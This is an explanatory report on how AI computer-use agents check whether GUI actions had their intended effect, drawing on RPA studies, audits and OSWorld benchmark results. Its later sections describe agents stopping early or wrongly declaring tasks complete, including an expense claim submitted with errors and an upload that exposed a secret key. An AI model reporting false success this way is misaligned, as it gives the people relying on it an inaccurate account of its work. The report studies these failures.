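# Verifying effects when AI agents act through interfaces built for humans

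## What a screen can and cannot tell an agent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and fields that people use. It reads the screen and sends clicks and keystrokes. Most of those clicks are meant to change something other than the screen. Pressing Save is meant to add a row to a database, and pressing Send is meant to put a message in someone else's inbox. The effect of an action is this change, in the system's records or beyond them, and verifying the effect means finding out whether it happened. A silent failure is an action that had no effect, or the wrong one, and raised no error. If the agent then reports the task as complete, the run is a false success.

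### Why agents work through screens

Programs normally exchange data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and get replies without using a screen. Much of the software that runs offices has no API, so Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened its managed remote desktops to AI agents on 5 May 2026. AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces now lets AI agents operate desktop applications (Preview)* (2026) lists mainframes, ERP systems (the large packages that handle accounts, stock and purchasing) and proprietary tools as targets. The longer announcement, AWS's *Modernize your workflows*, cites a 2024 report by the research firm Gartner that found 75% of organisations run legacy applications without modern APIs. The figure deserves some caution because AWS sells a product meant to solve this problem.

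Public audits suggest the same, though they count legacy systems rather than systems without an API. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that legacy systems make up about 28% of central government's technology, defining legacy by supplier support, cost and risk. The figure is an average of survey estimates, and around 15% of respondents could not estimate the size of their legacy estate. The review's examples are more directly relevant. People apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners, and caseworkers then retype the information into several separate legacy systems. The tax authority's systems in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, need additional software before they can share data through APIs.

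Replacing old systems is slow. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, lists the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation. They are between 23 and 60 years old, and eight use outdated programming languages. Agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems that the office singled out in 2019 by February 2025. An agent that works through the screen can start before a system is replaced. When GitHub (2026) gave its Copilot assistant control of desktop applications in October, it listed "legacy and GUI-only software" among the uses.

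Some of these systems give an agent even less information than an ordinary desktop program does. A terminal client displays a mainframe's text screens. On many IBM mainframes, what a user types stays in the client until a key such as Enter sends the whole screen, so a completed form may not yet have reached the mainframe. With a remote desktop, the program runs on another machine and the agent receives only a picture of it. The same limit affects Power Automate, a tool for robotic process automation (RPA), which uses scripts to repeat fixed steps on a screen. Microsoft's *Can't record in a VDI environment such as Citrix or RDP* explains that the tool's recorder cannot identify an application's elements because it receives an image of the remote desktop. Microsoft's *UI element isn't highlighted or an error occurs when hovering* recommends running a helper program on the remote machine, which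 requires permission to install software there.

### One turn of the loop

A program called a harness connects the model to the computer by taking the screenshots and carrying out the clicks. In the cycle that OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes, the developer sends the model a task, runs every action in its reply in order, and sends back a new screenshot, repeating until the model requests no more actions.

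Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent manual for the Claude models, uses the example of saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The harness sends the model a screenshot of the desktop. To open a web browser, the model outputs a left click at (512, 742), measured in pixels from the top left corner, and a request for another screenshot. The harness clicks there and returns a short text such as "OK" for the click and an image for the screenshot. The model uses the image to determine whether a browser opened, and the next turn begins.

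That "OK" means only that the harness issued the click without an error of its own. The model has to check the next image to see whether there was a button at that point and whether it did anything. Typing is even less precise, because the text goes into whatever field has keyboard focus. A model may also send a batch of actions in one reply, such as a click, typing and a keypress, and look at the screen only at the end. The harness stops a batch at the first action that fails, but it doesn't count a click on an empty part of the screen as a failure.

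In Anthropic's sample code, the agent loop ends when the model replies without a tool request. The code treats the task as complete, and nothing in the basic loop compares the outcome with what the user asked for. The same manual warns that Claude "sometimes assumes outcomes of its actions without explicitly checking their results", and suggests a prompt that tells the model to take and assess a screenshot after every step. This prompt addresses the failure to check, but a screenshot cannot verify an effect that the screen does not show.

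### Screenshots and accessibility trees

Operating systems and browsers also maintain an accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface that screen readers turn into speech for blind users. According to *OSWorld* (2024), a widely used test of computer-use agents, each node can hold an object's type (such as button, checkbox or paragraph), its state (such as checked or unchecked) and its position. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) notes that most current agents either send screenshots to a vision model or put the tree into the prompt as text. Some, including Copilot, use both.

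A screenshot can show the word "Send", but it usually does not show whether the word belongs to an enabled button or which control will receive the next keystroke (Liu, Zhong and Shi, *Tactile*, 2026). An accessibility tree can hold both facts, as well as the exact characters in a text field, so the agent need not judge from pixels whether a digit is a 1 or a 7. Tactile is a software layer that offers agents accessibility data first and falls back on text recognition and images. With it, OpenAI's Codex agent completed 55.3% of desktop tasks where applications exposed useful accessibility data, up from 45.2%. Where the data were missing or unreliable, completion rose from 27.8% to 33.3%. Tactile also adds a checking step after each action, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to the trees.

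Developers often leave descriptions out of accessibility trees. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, counted descriptions in a 2024 collection of Android screens used to train and test agents. Among elements that needed a description, mostly because they were images or controls without text, 57.27% had one. Among input controls (text fields, checkboxes, switches, pickers), the share was 27.21%, or 30.99% if the grey hint text inside a field counts as a name. These are lower bounds, since some of the elements without descriptions are decoration, and results for phone apps may not apply to accounting software. Still, the fields where people enter data are the ones an agent is least likely to find by name.

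Some built-in macOS panels, including System Settings, draw controls that have no accessibility tree at all, as *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports. On web pages that change as the user works, the page's structure, its accessibility tree and its visible state may not match, a problem that *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents for blind users, leaves for future work. Trees are also long and convey layout poorly. In *A11y-Compressor*, Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) cut the input to 22% of its length and restored some of the structure, and task success rose by 5.1 percentage points. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test that spans desktop, mobile and web, uses screenshots by default because not every application exposes clean structured data. Over a remote desktop without a helper program, an agent has to rely on screenshots because the tree stays on the remote machine.

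An accessibility tree describes the interface, just as a screenshot does. It can show that an Amount field contains exactly 250.00, but not whether the ledger records that amount.

### Five stages at which an action can fail

Between the model's decision to click and the effect that somebody wanted lie five stages.

1. Input delivered: the click or keystroke reaches the intended place on the intended machine. Resizing is a common way to lose it. The harness shrinks a screenshot to save on processing, the model picks a point on the small picture, and the harness clicks the same numbers on the full-size screen. Every click then lands short of its target and "Nothing errors", in the words of Orgo, a vendor of virtual computers for agents.
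2. Control reacted: the button or field responds. A Send button that is still grey, because the form lacks a recipient, ignores the click.
3. Application accepted: the program takes the input as valid. A booking form refuses a date in the wrong format and puts the message at the top of the page, out of view.
4. Record stored: the data reach the file or database. A network drive drops out halfway through a save, while the editor window goes on showing the new text.
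5. Outside consequence followed: whatever the record was meant to set off takes place. An email sits in the Sent folder, and a minute later the recipient's server rejects it.

Each stage can fail by doing nothing or by doing the wrong thing. A click that misses its target may land on blank space, or it may hit the neighbouring button, in which case the remaining stages can all run without error for the wrong button.

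The screen shows a good deal about the early stages and less about each later one. Research on agents also focuses more on the early stages. Liu and colleagues list the possible causes of a failed step as a stale observation, an ambiguous target, a mistake in converting coordinates, the wrong focus, an application that does not respond, and weak verification. Weak verification concerns the checking, and nearly all the others belong to choosing the target or to the first two stages. That focus is reasonable for a desktop tool, but an organisation that pays suppliers cares mostly about the last two stages.

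### A screenshot as a rendering of state

Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), of the chipmaker NVIDIA, put the matter in a compact form in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, a test of whether models can work out what happened between screenshots. They write the state of a desktop at time *t* as

*s*ₜ = (*v*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *p*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

Here *v* is the visible interface. The hidden application state, *h*, includes which field has focus, what the clipboard holds, and which edits sit in memory without having reached the disk. The third part, *p*, is what persists: files, saved documents, attachments and, if one extends the model to business software, database records. Running processes make up *r*, including whether a program has hung. The task context, *c*, covers such things as corrections that the user has made along the way and safety constraints. A screenshot is then

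*o*ₜ = *R*(*s*ₜ)

where *R* stands for rendering, the drawing of the state on the screen.

Different states can produce nearly the same picture. A document with unsaved changes and the same document just after a save differ in *h* and in *p*, and the difference decides whether the work survives a power cut. Pillai and colleagues point out that the two may differ on the screen by only a single character in the title bar, and some saves change no visible pixels. If an unsaved state *s* and a saved state *s′* give exactly the same image, so that *R*(*s*) = *R*(*s′*), any rule that decides from that image alone must give both the same verdict and be wrong about one of them. The missing information is not in the image, so getting it takes a different observation rather than a better vision model. In a practice exercise from OpenAI, for example, a script types a note into an editor on a Linux desktop,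 saves it, and then reads the file itself, separately from the screen, before it prints "Verified".

Besides the current screenshot, an agent has a record of its actions. If it pressed Ctrl+S, it can reasonably infer that the file was saved, because Ctrl+S nearly always works. But this inference relies on how the software normally behaves, so the agent would reach the same conclusion if the disk were full and the save had failed.

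Most agents receive separate screenshots rather than video, so they never see what happens in between. They can miss an error message that fades after two seconds. The next screenshot can also arrive before the program has finished drawing, or show a notification unrelated to the action. Desktop-Delta Bench gives some idea of how often a before-and-after pair is ambiguous even to people. A recorder logged human work on a Linux desktop and extracted one frame from just before each action and one from just after. Even with clean recordings and time to examine them, reviewers kept only 1,550 of the 2,732 pairs, rejecting about 43% because they could not defend one particular action as the cause. The standard was strict, since the frames had to settle details such as the exact text typed, and the rate does not directly measure how often screenshots of payment forms are ambiguous.

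The model's five-part state *s* also leaves out external parties and systems, such as a bank, a supplier or a recipient's mail server. It therefore covers whether a record was stored, which depends on *p*, but not whether the outside consequence followed.

Visible change and real effect can therefore combine in four ways:

| | The effect happened | The effect did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| The screen changed | A confirmation appears and the record exists | A form clears itself although the server refused the entry |
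| The screen did not change | A keyboard shortcut saves a file without altering a pixel | A click lands on a grey button |

An agent that takes visible change as proof of an effect will report success when a form clears without being submitted. It will also conclude that a save failed if the screen doesn't change, and save again. Repeating an action for this reason is harmless when saving a file, but it could mean paying a bill twice.

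### A supplier payment over a remote desktop

Suppose a company asks an agent to enter a supplier payment of 4,180.00, reference INV-20731, in an old accounts package. The package runs on a server and has no API, and the agent sees it over a remote desktop as an image with no accessibility tree, which is an ordinary set-up. The agent must open the payment form, pick the supplier, type the amount and the reference, and click Post. After a successful entry, the form goes blank, ready for the next payment.

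The input may not arrive intact. Remote sessions lag, and one dropped keystroke turns 4180.00 into 418.00. If the connection freezes, the agent may keep clicking based on the last image it received.

The controls may react unexpectedly. If the cursor never left the Reference field, the amount ends up in that field, after the invoice number. Or the first click on Post may only move the cursor out of the Amount field, so that a second click is needed to post the entry.

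The package may then reject the entry, because the accounting period has closed or because INV-20731 already exists, and show the reason as a short code at the bottom of the window. It may also accept the entry without recording a payment, for instance by saving it as a draft for a supervisor to approve.

If the package clears the form and then loses its database connection before it writes the row, the form will be blank but the payment won't be stored. A row may also exist with the wrong contents. A reference field with room for only eight characters would cut a longer invoice number to INV-2073, and the payment might be recorded under another supplier with a similar name.

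Finally, the supplier can go unpaid even if every field in the record is correct. The package collects the day's payments in a file for the bank. That night, hours after the agent's session has ended, the file may fail to go out, or the bank may reject the payment because the supplier has closed the account.

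## Why software robots broke before AI agents

Long before AI agents, companies used RPA robots to make entries like this supplier payment. A robot finds each control by a stored description, acts on it and moves to the next step in its script. GUI test scripts use the same technique to check whether a program still works. Researchers have measured breakage more carefully in test scripts than in RPA robots, so much of the evidence comes from testing.

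### How a robot finds a control

A script needs a way to identify the button or field it should use. *Scripted GUI Testing of Android Open-Source Apps* (Coppola, Morisio and colleagues, 2019) describes three generations of tools for this. The oldest store screen coordinates, such as 640 pixels from the left edge and 410 from the top. Later tools use what RPA developers call a selector, which describes the control through the interface's structure, such as the text field named Amount in the window titled Payments. Image-matching tools store a small picture of the control and search the screen for the same pattern.

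Each method depends on different things staying the same. With typical settings, the results look like this:

| What changes | Coordinates | Image match | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control moves | Clicks whatever is now at that point | Still finds it, unless something similar is on the screen | Finds it by name, but may pick the wrong field if the selector counts positions |
| The label changes | No effect | Finds no match and stops | Stops if the selector uses the label |
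| The resolution changes | Clicks the wrong point | Often finds no match and stops | Usually no effect |
| The page loads slowly | Clicks on the old page or on blank space | Waits, then stops at a time limit | Waits, then stops, or acts on a half-loaded page |

A click at stored coordinates almost never raises an error, because any point on the screen can receive a click. Suppose an update to the accounts package adds a Discount field where the Amount field used to be. The robot types 4180.00 into Discount, and if the package accepts that, the script finishes without an error. A selector that looks for the name "Amount" would still find the right field, but one that looks for the third text field on the form would find the wrong one.

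In The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break*, Stephan Blasilli, who runs business transformation at an energy company, recommends searching for a field's description instead of relying on the screen layout, or using keyboard shortcuts where they exist. But the next release may change the description too, according to the article. Over a remote desktop without a helper program, the robot has no selectors and must work from images or coordinates.

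Robots also break for reasons other than layout. TechTarget's *Effective QA practices for RPA bot maintenance* lists patches, browser upgrades, a reset screen resolution, expired credentials and database maintenance among the causes, and adds that developers often fail to allow for slow systems during batch runs. In the typical failure it describes, the robot gets stuck until a person steps in. If that happens at night, staff find the work undone in the morning.

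### Stopping and carrying on

A stuck robot is a nuisance, but somebody finds out. Silent failures are harder to find because the log of the run looks normal.

In *Prevalence and Maintenance of Automated Functional Tests for Web Applications*, Christophe, Stevens and colleagues give a small example of how this happens. Their program collects search results from the code-hosting site GitHub using Selenium, a library for controlling a web browser from a script. It first checks the page's headings for the words "Whoa there!", which GitHub displays to visitors who send too many requests. If the words are absent, the program finds all the page elements with a certain class name (a label in the page's code), one for each search result, and copies out the details.

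If GitHub rewords the notice, the program no longer recognises it, keeps exceeding the limit and misses results. If GitHub renames the class, the search for elements returns an empty list. Some searches legitimately have no hits, so the program copies nothing and finishes normally. A robot that pays every invoice marked "Approved" could fail in the same way. If a new release changes the word to "Authorised", the robot will find no invoices, pay nobody and finish without an error.

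Timing can produce intermittent failures. Testers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on the next although nobody has changed the code. Interface tests are prone to this because the script and the program run at their own speeds. If the script pauses for two seconds but the server takes three, the keystrokes go to whichever field still has the focus. Waiting for a particular control to appear is safer, though the control can appear before its data has loaded.

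Test scripts contain assertions, which compare what is on the screen with what should be there, such as a particular total in a particular field. An RPA script may have no assertions, so a wrong entry that would fail a test could go unnoticed when a production robot only clicks and types. Studies of test maintenance therefore measure how often interface changes break scripts, but not how often a robot without assertions would have kept running despite the change.

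### How often interface changes break scripts

Coppola and colleagues searched about 20,000 open-source Android projects on GitHub for tests written with six popular tools. In the projects that had such tests, about 8% of the lines that developers modified were test code. The researchers read 1,724 files showing changes to test code and compiled from them a list of 28 causes. Changes to the definition or arrangement of the GUI accounted for about half of the test modifications on average.

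Their definition of a fragile test covers any test that needs work because the application changed, even when the application does something new and the test ought to change with it. Some of the 8% is therefore ordinary upkeep. In the same group's earlier case study of a small set of tests on one popular app, however, changes in appearance alone could require repairs to as many as 75% of the tests.

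For web applications, Christophe and colleagues started from 4,287 GitHub repositories that mentioned Selenium in December 2013. They kept 287 reasonably mature ones and closely studied eight that each had at least 40 Selenium files. Between changes to the tests, developers made an average of about 11 commits (saved sets of changes) that touched only other files, with a median of four. One project updated its tests after about every five other commits, while another did so after about every 75 and eventually deleted its tests as obsolete.

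The study also followed individual test files until developers deleted or rewrote them beyond recognition. Three quarters of the files that reached that point had been modified at most three times. This calculation leaves out the roughly 80% of files that were still in use, which could have biased it towards fragile tests, but the number of modifications stayed the same when the researchers included those files.

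Christophe and colleagues also quote much larger figures from earlier work. Between two successive releases of Adobe's Acrobat Reader, 74% of the test scripts broke, and a simple change to one part of a GUI can cause defects in 30% to 70% of a system's scripts. These figures come from particular products and older tools, so they are poor predictors for an accounts package updated once a year, but they show why a working robot needs checking after any update. Updates should break robots less often on systems that rarely change, including many legacy systems, but these systems can still load slowly or receive unexpected data.

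### What consultants and auditors report about RPA

Evidence about RPA itself is thinner. For *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation*, Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024) interviewed six consultants, one of them in-house, for a little over five hours in total during the summer of 2021. They identified 16 challenges in five groups: process-related, technical, resource-related, psychological and coordinative.

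Several of the technical challenges match those in the testing studies. The consultants named changes to applications, infrastructure and source data, as well as inconsistent or insufficient error handling. One said that developers must correct the robot's code when the user interface changes, whereas a system-based interface is more stable. Another warned that repeated adaptation to changing source data could ruin the business case. Much of the list is unrelated to screens, including missing process documentation, staff who fear for their jobs, and IT departments that hear about the project too late. Kraus and colleagues based their typology on six interviews, so it can show which problems exist but not how common each one is.

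Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government agencies, have looked at what happens once robots are running. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the government, had 119 active robots by December 2022. In GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), auditors warned that a robot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. The agency's own policy required three checks meant to catch such problems:

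- Baseline monitoring was supposed to raise an alert if a robot read, wrote or moved more data than it should. GSA never built it.
- The people who ran the robots were supposed to review the activity logs every week for errors in logic or processing. GSA never gave them access to the logs.
- Each robot was supposed to have a full review every year before GSA approved it for continued use. GSA did not complete these reviews.

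Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 the agency removed all three from the policy. GSA accepted the auditors' recommendations but, as FedScoop reported, disputed some of the conclusions. The audit does not document a mass overwrite. Because GSA never reviewed its logs, it could not say with much confidence how many smaller errors its robots had made.

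The audits also found that agencies overstated what the robots achieved. GSA had said that its robots freed more than 240,000 working hours a year, but it had not checked the hours with the people who used the robots. Its inspector general called the figure inaccurate and unreliable in 2023. A later GSA OIG review, *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan*, concluded that the agency had dealt with the audit's recommendations. The housing department, HUD, reported 14 robots saving 13,644 hours a year, but its inspector general found seven robots saving 1,015, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023). The recommendations in HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) included central logging of what the robots did.

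Both agencies reported saving hours but had not confirmed the savings with evidence from outside the RPA programme. Hours saved don't measure whether records are correct, but an agency makes a similar mistake if it counts completed runs as correct entries. None of these audits gives a rate of wrong entries per thousand robot actions, which would be the most useful figure.

### The claim that 30 to 50% of first projects fail

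Discussions of RPA almost always cite the claim that 30 to 50% of initial projects fail. The figure comes from *Get ready for robots* (2016), a marketing paper by the consultancy EY, credited to Chris Lamberton. EY writes that it has delivered RPA in 20 countries, that companies often call it in after a failed first attempt, and that it has "seen as many as 30 to 50%" of initial projects fail.

The paper does not define failure or give the number of projects, the period or the method. A firm hired to rescue failed projects will also see a higher share of failures than there is among all projects, and it has a commercial interest in the problem. The words "as many as" suggest an upper end rather than an average.

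EY's paper states that the failure rate "isn't a reflection of the technology" and lists ten common issues, nearly all to do with management. Companies leave RPA to the IT department, start without a business case, choose processes that are too complex or forget to arrange the infrastructure. In the paper's worked example, a project takes 10 to 15 weeks instead of two to four, after which senior managers may lose patience. The closest the paper comes to discussing robots failing while they use an interface is a warning that poorly trained staff may overlook error handling.

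Later writers stated the claim more firmly and changed its date. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) already calls it the finding of "an EY study". AiiA Network's *A quick-trigger guide to identifying the path to success* credits a 2017 report. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2025), a research paper, says the projects fail "during implementation" and attributes RPA failures mainly to technical limitations, the opposite of EY's view. Kraus and colleagues give a similar figure of around 50%, but for all RPA projects rather than just first ones, and cite Herm and colleagues for it.

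Deloitte's 2017 survey, *The robots are ready. Are you?*, reported more favorable results than EY. RPA met or exceeded expectations for better compliance in 92% of responses, for quality and accuracy in 90%, and for cost reduction in 59%. But Deloitte also sells RPA services, and people whose projects are going well may be more willing to answer. Neither source establishes how many projects fail. The EY figure is also not evidence of how often robots click the wrong thing, because EY was not describing that.

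### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent that rereads the screen at each step doesn't depend on stored coordinates or the exact wording of a label. If the Amount field moves to the other side of the form, or its label changes to "Payment amount", the agent can still find it. This removes a large share of the failures that the testing studies counted.

When a selector finds nothing, a script normally halts and somebody investigates. An agent in the same position looks for the next most plausible field, which removes a useful stop. The agent will usually choose correctly, but when it doesn't, it makes an entry in the wrong place instead of leaving a "control not found" error in a log. This argument is plausible, and experiments could test it. If it is right, agents should stop less often than robots after an interface change and produce more wrong effects per stop avoided.

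*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared the RPA tool UiPath with Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, on three standard exercises. UiPath succeeded in all ten runs of each exercise. The agent succeeded in nine of ten runs when watching a share price and in six of ten when copying data from four invoices. With so few runs, neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 1 and *p* = 0.087).

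The remaining exercise, a web form whose fields move after every entry, was the most relevant. The agent found the right fields, but the session kept freezing, so the researchers ran the agent only once and counted that run as a failure. UiPath completed the same form ten times out of ten, which shows that a robot with well-chosen selectors can cope with a changing layout if its developer expects one. On the invoices, a typical failure began when the agent opened an office program it did not need. Průcha and colleagues did not separate runs that stopped from runs that ended with wrong data, so we can learn little about silent failure from their results.

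Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, come closer, because they checked every document. They built a scripted robot and an agent to download breast-scan reports from a Brazilian laboratory's web portal. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model. Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The two rounds included 142 reports to collect and 314 other items to leave alone.

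| | Scripted robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports downloaded | 142 of 142 | 137 of 142 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Mean time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

Each wrong download was a small silent failure, because a file arrived but it was not one the doctor needed. The agent made about twice as many of these as the robot, and it also missed five reports. Yet both systems had 100% success rates on the individual steps (logging in, finding the patient, downloading all the expected reports). Schulz and colleagues do not explain how the agent could score 100% on downloading all the expected reports and still miss five. Pooling the rounds may have hidden the gap, since the agent missed all five in the first round and collected every report in the second.

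The robot's errors complicate the argument that fixed scripts fail visibly. Its script looked for the report in the largest frame on the page (a frame is a page embedded in another page). Sometimes that frame held something else or was still loading. Because there is always a largest frame, the script always picked one and never raised an error. A developer had written a flexible rule into a rigid script, and it failed silently, as one might fear an agent would. The risk of silent failure therefore depends on whether a system has a fallback for unexpected conditions, and on what checks that fallback.

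The agent in this study had instructions for several fallbacks, including working around technical error messages rather than starting again, and searching by first name alone if a patient's full name brought no result. The first-name search could have led it to another patient's records. Four patients on the list had no active registration at the laboratory, which accidentally tested this risk. The agent correctly failed to find them, which is encouraging, but four cases is a very small sample.

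The script was also easier to repair than the agent. The developers traced its wrong downloads to how it chose a frame, corrected that logic, and did not see the fault again in later tests. The share of correct reports the agent collected rose from 93% in the first round to 100% in the second with the same patients and instructions, and the researchers could not explain the change. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence about the next run for an agent than for a script.

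Neither study confirms the prediction about interface changes. The laboratory's portal kept the same layout, and the one exercise with a moving layout had only one agent run, which did not finish. Both studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, and the Brazilian agent relied on ordinary code to filter and download reports, so its errors can't all be attributed to the model. A proper test would vary labels, positions and loading times, run both systems many times, and count stopped runs and wrong records separately.

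Many companies will use both software robots and AI agents. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established automation platforms, including RPA, now let users add AI agents as steps in workflows that typically start on a schedule and run unattended. In such a workflow, an agent's wrong guess becomes the input to the next scripted step. A script halts by default when it cannot find what it needs, but an agent's designer has to decide which unexpected conditions should stop the agent.

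## How often current agents fail to confirm their results

Researchers seldom publish an agent's rate of false success, the figure that people who delegate work to agents would most like to know. They mostly publish success rates, and some now also analyze the failed runs. This evidence shows fairly well where agents fail to check their results, but only roughly how often.

### Short tasks and long tasks

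OSWorld-Verified, the July 2025 revision of the OSWorld test, consists of tasks on a real desktop that typically take a person about two minutes. In the original study, *OSWorld*, people completed 72.36% of the tasks. The best single model in late July 2025 completed 43.9%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0%, according to developer-reported figures compiled by R&D World (2026), and in August it scored 86.0% in the official table.

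The comparison with people is rough because, as Epoch AI points out, the test's makers keep revising the task instructions. The test scores only the final state, so a pass does not show that the agent confirmed anything. An agent that clicks Save without checking the result will pass whenever the save works.

Agents score lower on longer tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, and a task counts as complete only if all of its checkpoints pass. The best agent in June 2026 completed 20.6% of the tasks, with an average partial score of 54.8%. These figures are out of date, but the newer ones come from changed versions of the test.

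| Test version | Agent | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 tasks | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, August 2026 tasks, modified by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0, August 2026 tasks, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 89.3% |
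| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 79.5% |

The August rows come from Steel.dev, which tracks published scores and warns against comparing them across versions of the test. The newest figures are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra scored about seven points higher on version 2.1 than on 2.0, and Fable 5.1 scored about six points higher, at 83.5%. So part of the improvement since the summer probably comes from the change in test version.

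The score also depends on who runs the test. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 completed 39.6% of tasks, according to Vellum, a software vendor. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, got 31.4% for the same model in a separate run.

Progress has clearly been fast by any of these figures, but a high partial score can hide a lot of unfinished work. If the tasks in version 2.1 still have about 27 checkpoints of equal weight, an agent that scores 89.3% misses about three per task on average. In a supplier payment, one of those could be the check that the amount is correct. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks taken from the work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

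Agents also complete a smaller share of long tasks than short ones. In the June results, GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20%. Neither they nor the two weaker models in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Some of this drop occurs because errors compound. An agent that gets each of five critical steps right 80% of the time, independently, gets all five right only about 33% of the time. A check that catches and repairs an error at one step would raise the success rate for the whole task.

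### Runs that ended too early

The most direct evidence about false success comes from XLANG Lab's labels for the June runs. GPT-5.5 read a structured report of each run and added a label for each kind of behaviour it found. People then verified the labels.

| Runs out of 108 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 14 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
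| Stopped early or wrongly declared completion | 90 | 86 | 84 | 81 |
| Ran short of steps or time | 1 | 26 | 13 | 34 |
| Repeated actions or recovery attempts without progress | 61 | 98 | 88 | 103 |
| Ended in a plausible but inexact state | 92 | 91 | 97 | 103 |

Between 75% and 83% of the runs therefore ended before the agent had finished or sufficiently checked the work. In the most striking case, GPT-5.5 used an average of 95 of its 500 allowed steps, and only one of its runs reached the limit. Its completion rate was about the same with limits of 150, 300 or 500 steps, since extra steps are of little use to an agent that has already decided it is done.

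These percentages cover more than false success, because the label also applies to runs that stopped with an open question or without enough checking, whether or not the agent said the task was complete. The labelling model also had access to the score, and almost any failed run that the agent ended itself will look premature in hindsight. The tasks are hard by design, and an agent that fails fewer of them has fewer chances to mistake failure for success. Still, the pattern held for models from three developers, and the step limit was not the obstacle in most of these runs.

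Another label marks runs in which the state on the screen, or the state the agent intended, may have differed from what the environment or the scorer recorded. It applied to 31% to 43% of runs, depending on the model. The label covers relevant cases, such as stale sessions, but also resets of the test environment and scoring errors. Some failures were therefore caused by the test itself. In one run, Opus 4.7 completed a visa form and lost marks only because the scorer mishandled the format of an answer.

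### Where the effort went

XLANG Lab also divided the runs into windows of five steps and classified the activity in each. Locating things on the screen accounted for 15.5% of the windows, working out how a tool behaves for 13.8%, extracting information for 12.8%, carrying out actions for 10.1%, and verification for 9.8%.

The 9.8% share is nearly as much as the agents spent on carrying out the actions, and there is no comparable figure for people, so on its own it does not look negligent. The share for correction is more worrying. Recovery and repair together stayed below 7% of the budget for every model, and Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and roughly 3% on repair. Agents sometimes noticed a problem but left the plan unchanged.

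*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that more monitoring and self-repair should bring large gains on long tasks. That is plausible, but the study compared how different models already behaved and did not test whether making an agent check more improves its results. Spending more steps on the wrong check would not help much, as some individual runs show.

### An expense claim with a report number

In one task, the agent has to claim the costs of a conference and a talk through ExpenseFlow, an imitation of a legacy reimbursement portal. A policy document gives the account code for each type of expense. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the claimant's employee number appears only in an earlier report.

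The published run took 493 steps. The agent read the policy, then the receipts. One receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, listed the room, fees and taxes separately, so the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99. At step 249 it filtered the bank transactions to show travel and compared the charges with the receipts. It later wrote a script that assembled three evidence documents, filled in five expense lines, attached the documents and chose an approver. At step 492 it submitted the claim. The portal displayed the report number ER-2026-0530-001, and the run ended.

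The claim scored 0.76 out of 1. It had an error in the location for the daily allowance, and some images were missing from the attachments.

The agent compared every receipt with the bank record, as the policy required. But that comparison tested only the information going into the form. The report number confirmed that the portal had stored a claim, not that its fields were right. Of the five stages at which an action can fail, this failure belongs to the one where the record exists but has the wrong contents. The agent could have caught the errors by reopening the stored report, comparing each line with the policy and opening each attachment. By then it had seven of its 500 steps left, so a developer who wants this check has to allow enough steps for it.

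Two other runs went wrong in a similar way:

- An agent had to rebuild a metal bracket in FreeCAD, a design program, from an engineering drawing. It exported the model, confirmed that the file existed on disk and looked at the bracket from the front. The run scored 0.35 because the main cylinder had the wrong diameter and the slots were off. Measuring the exported model against the drawing would have shown this.
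- Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to upload a programming project to GitLab, a site for sharing code. It opened the site afterwards and saw all the expected files, which was a sensible check of the main task, and it got full marks for that. One of the files contained a secret access key, which the agent had seen while reading the code. A search of the files for keys before the upload would have caught it.

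In both cases the agent confirmed that something had arrived, which is the easiest property to confirm and often the least informative.

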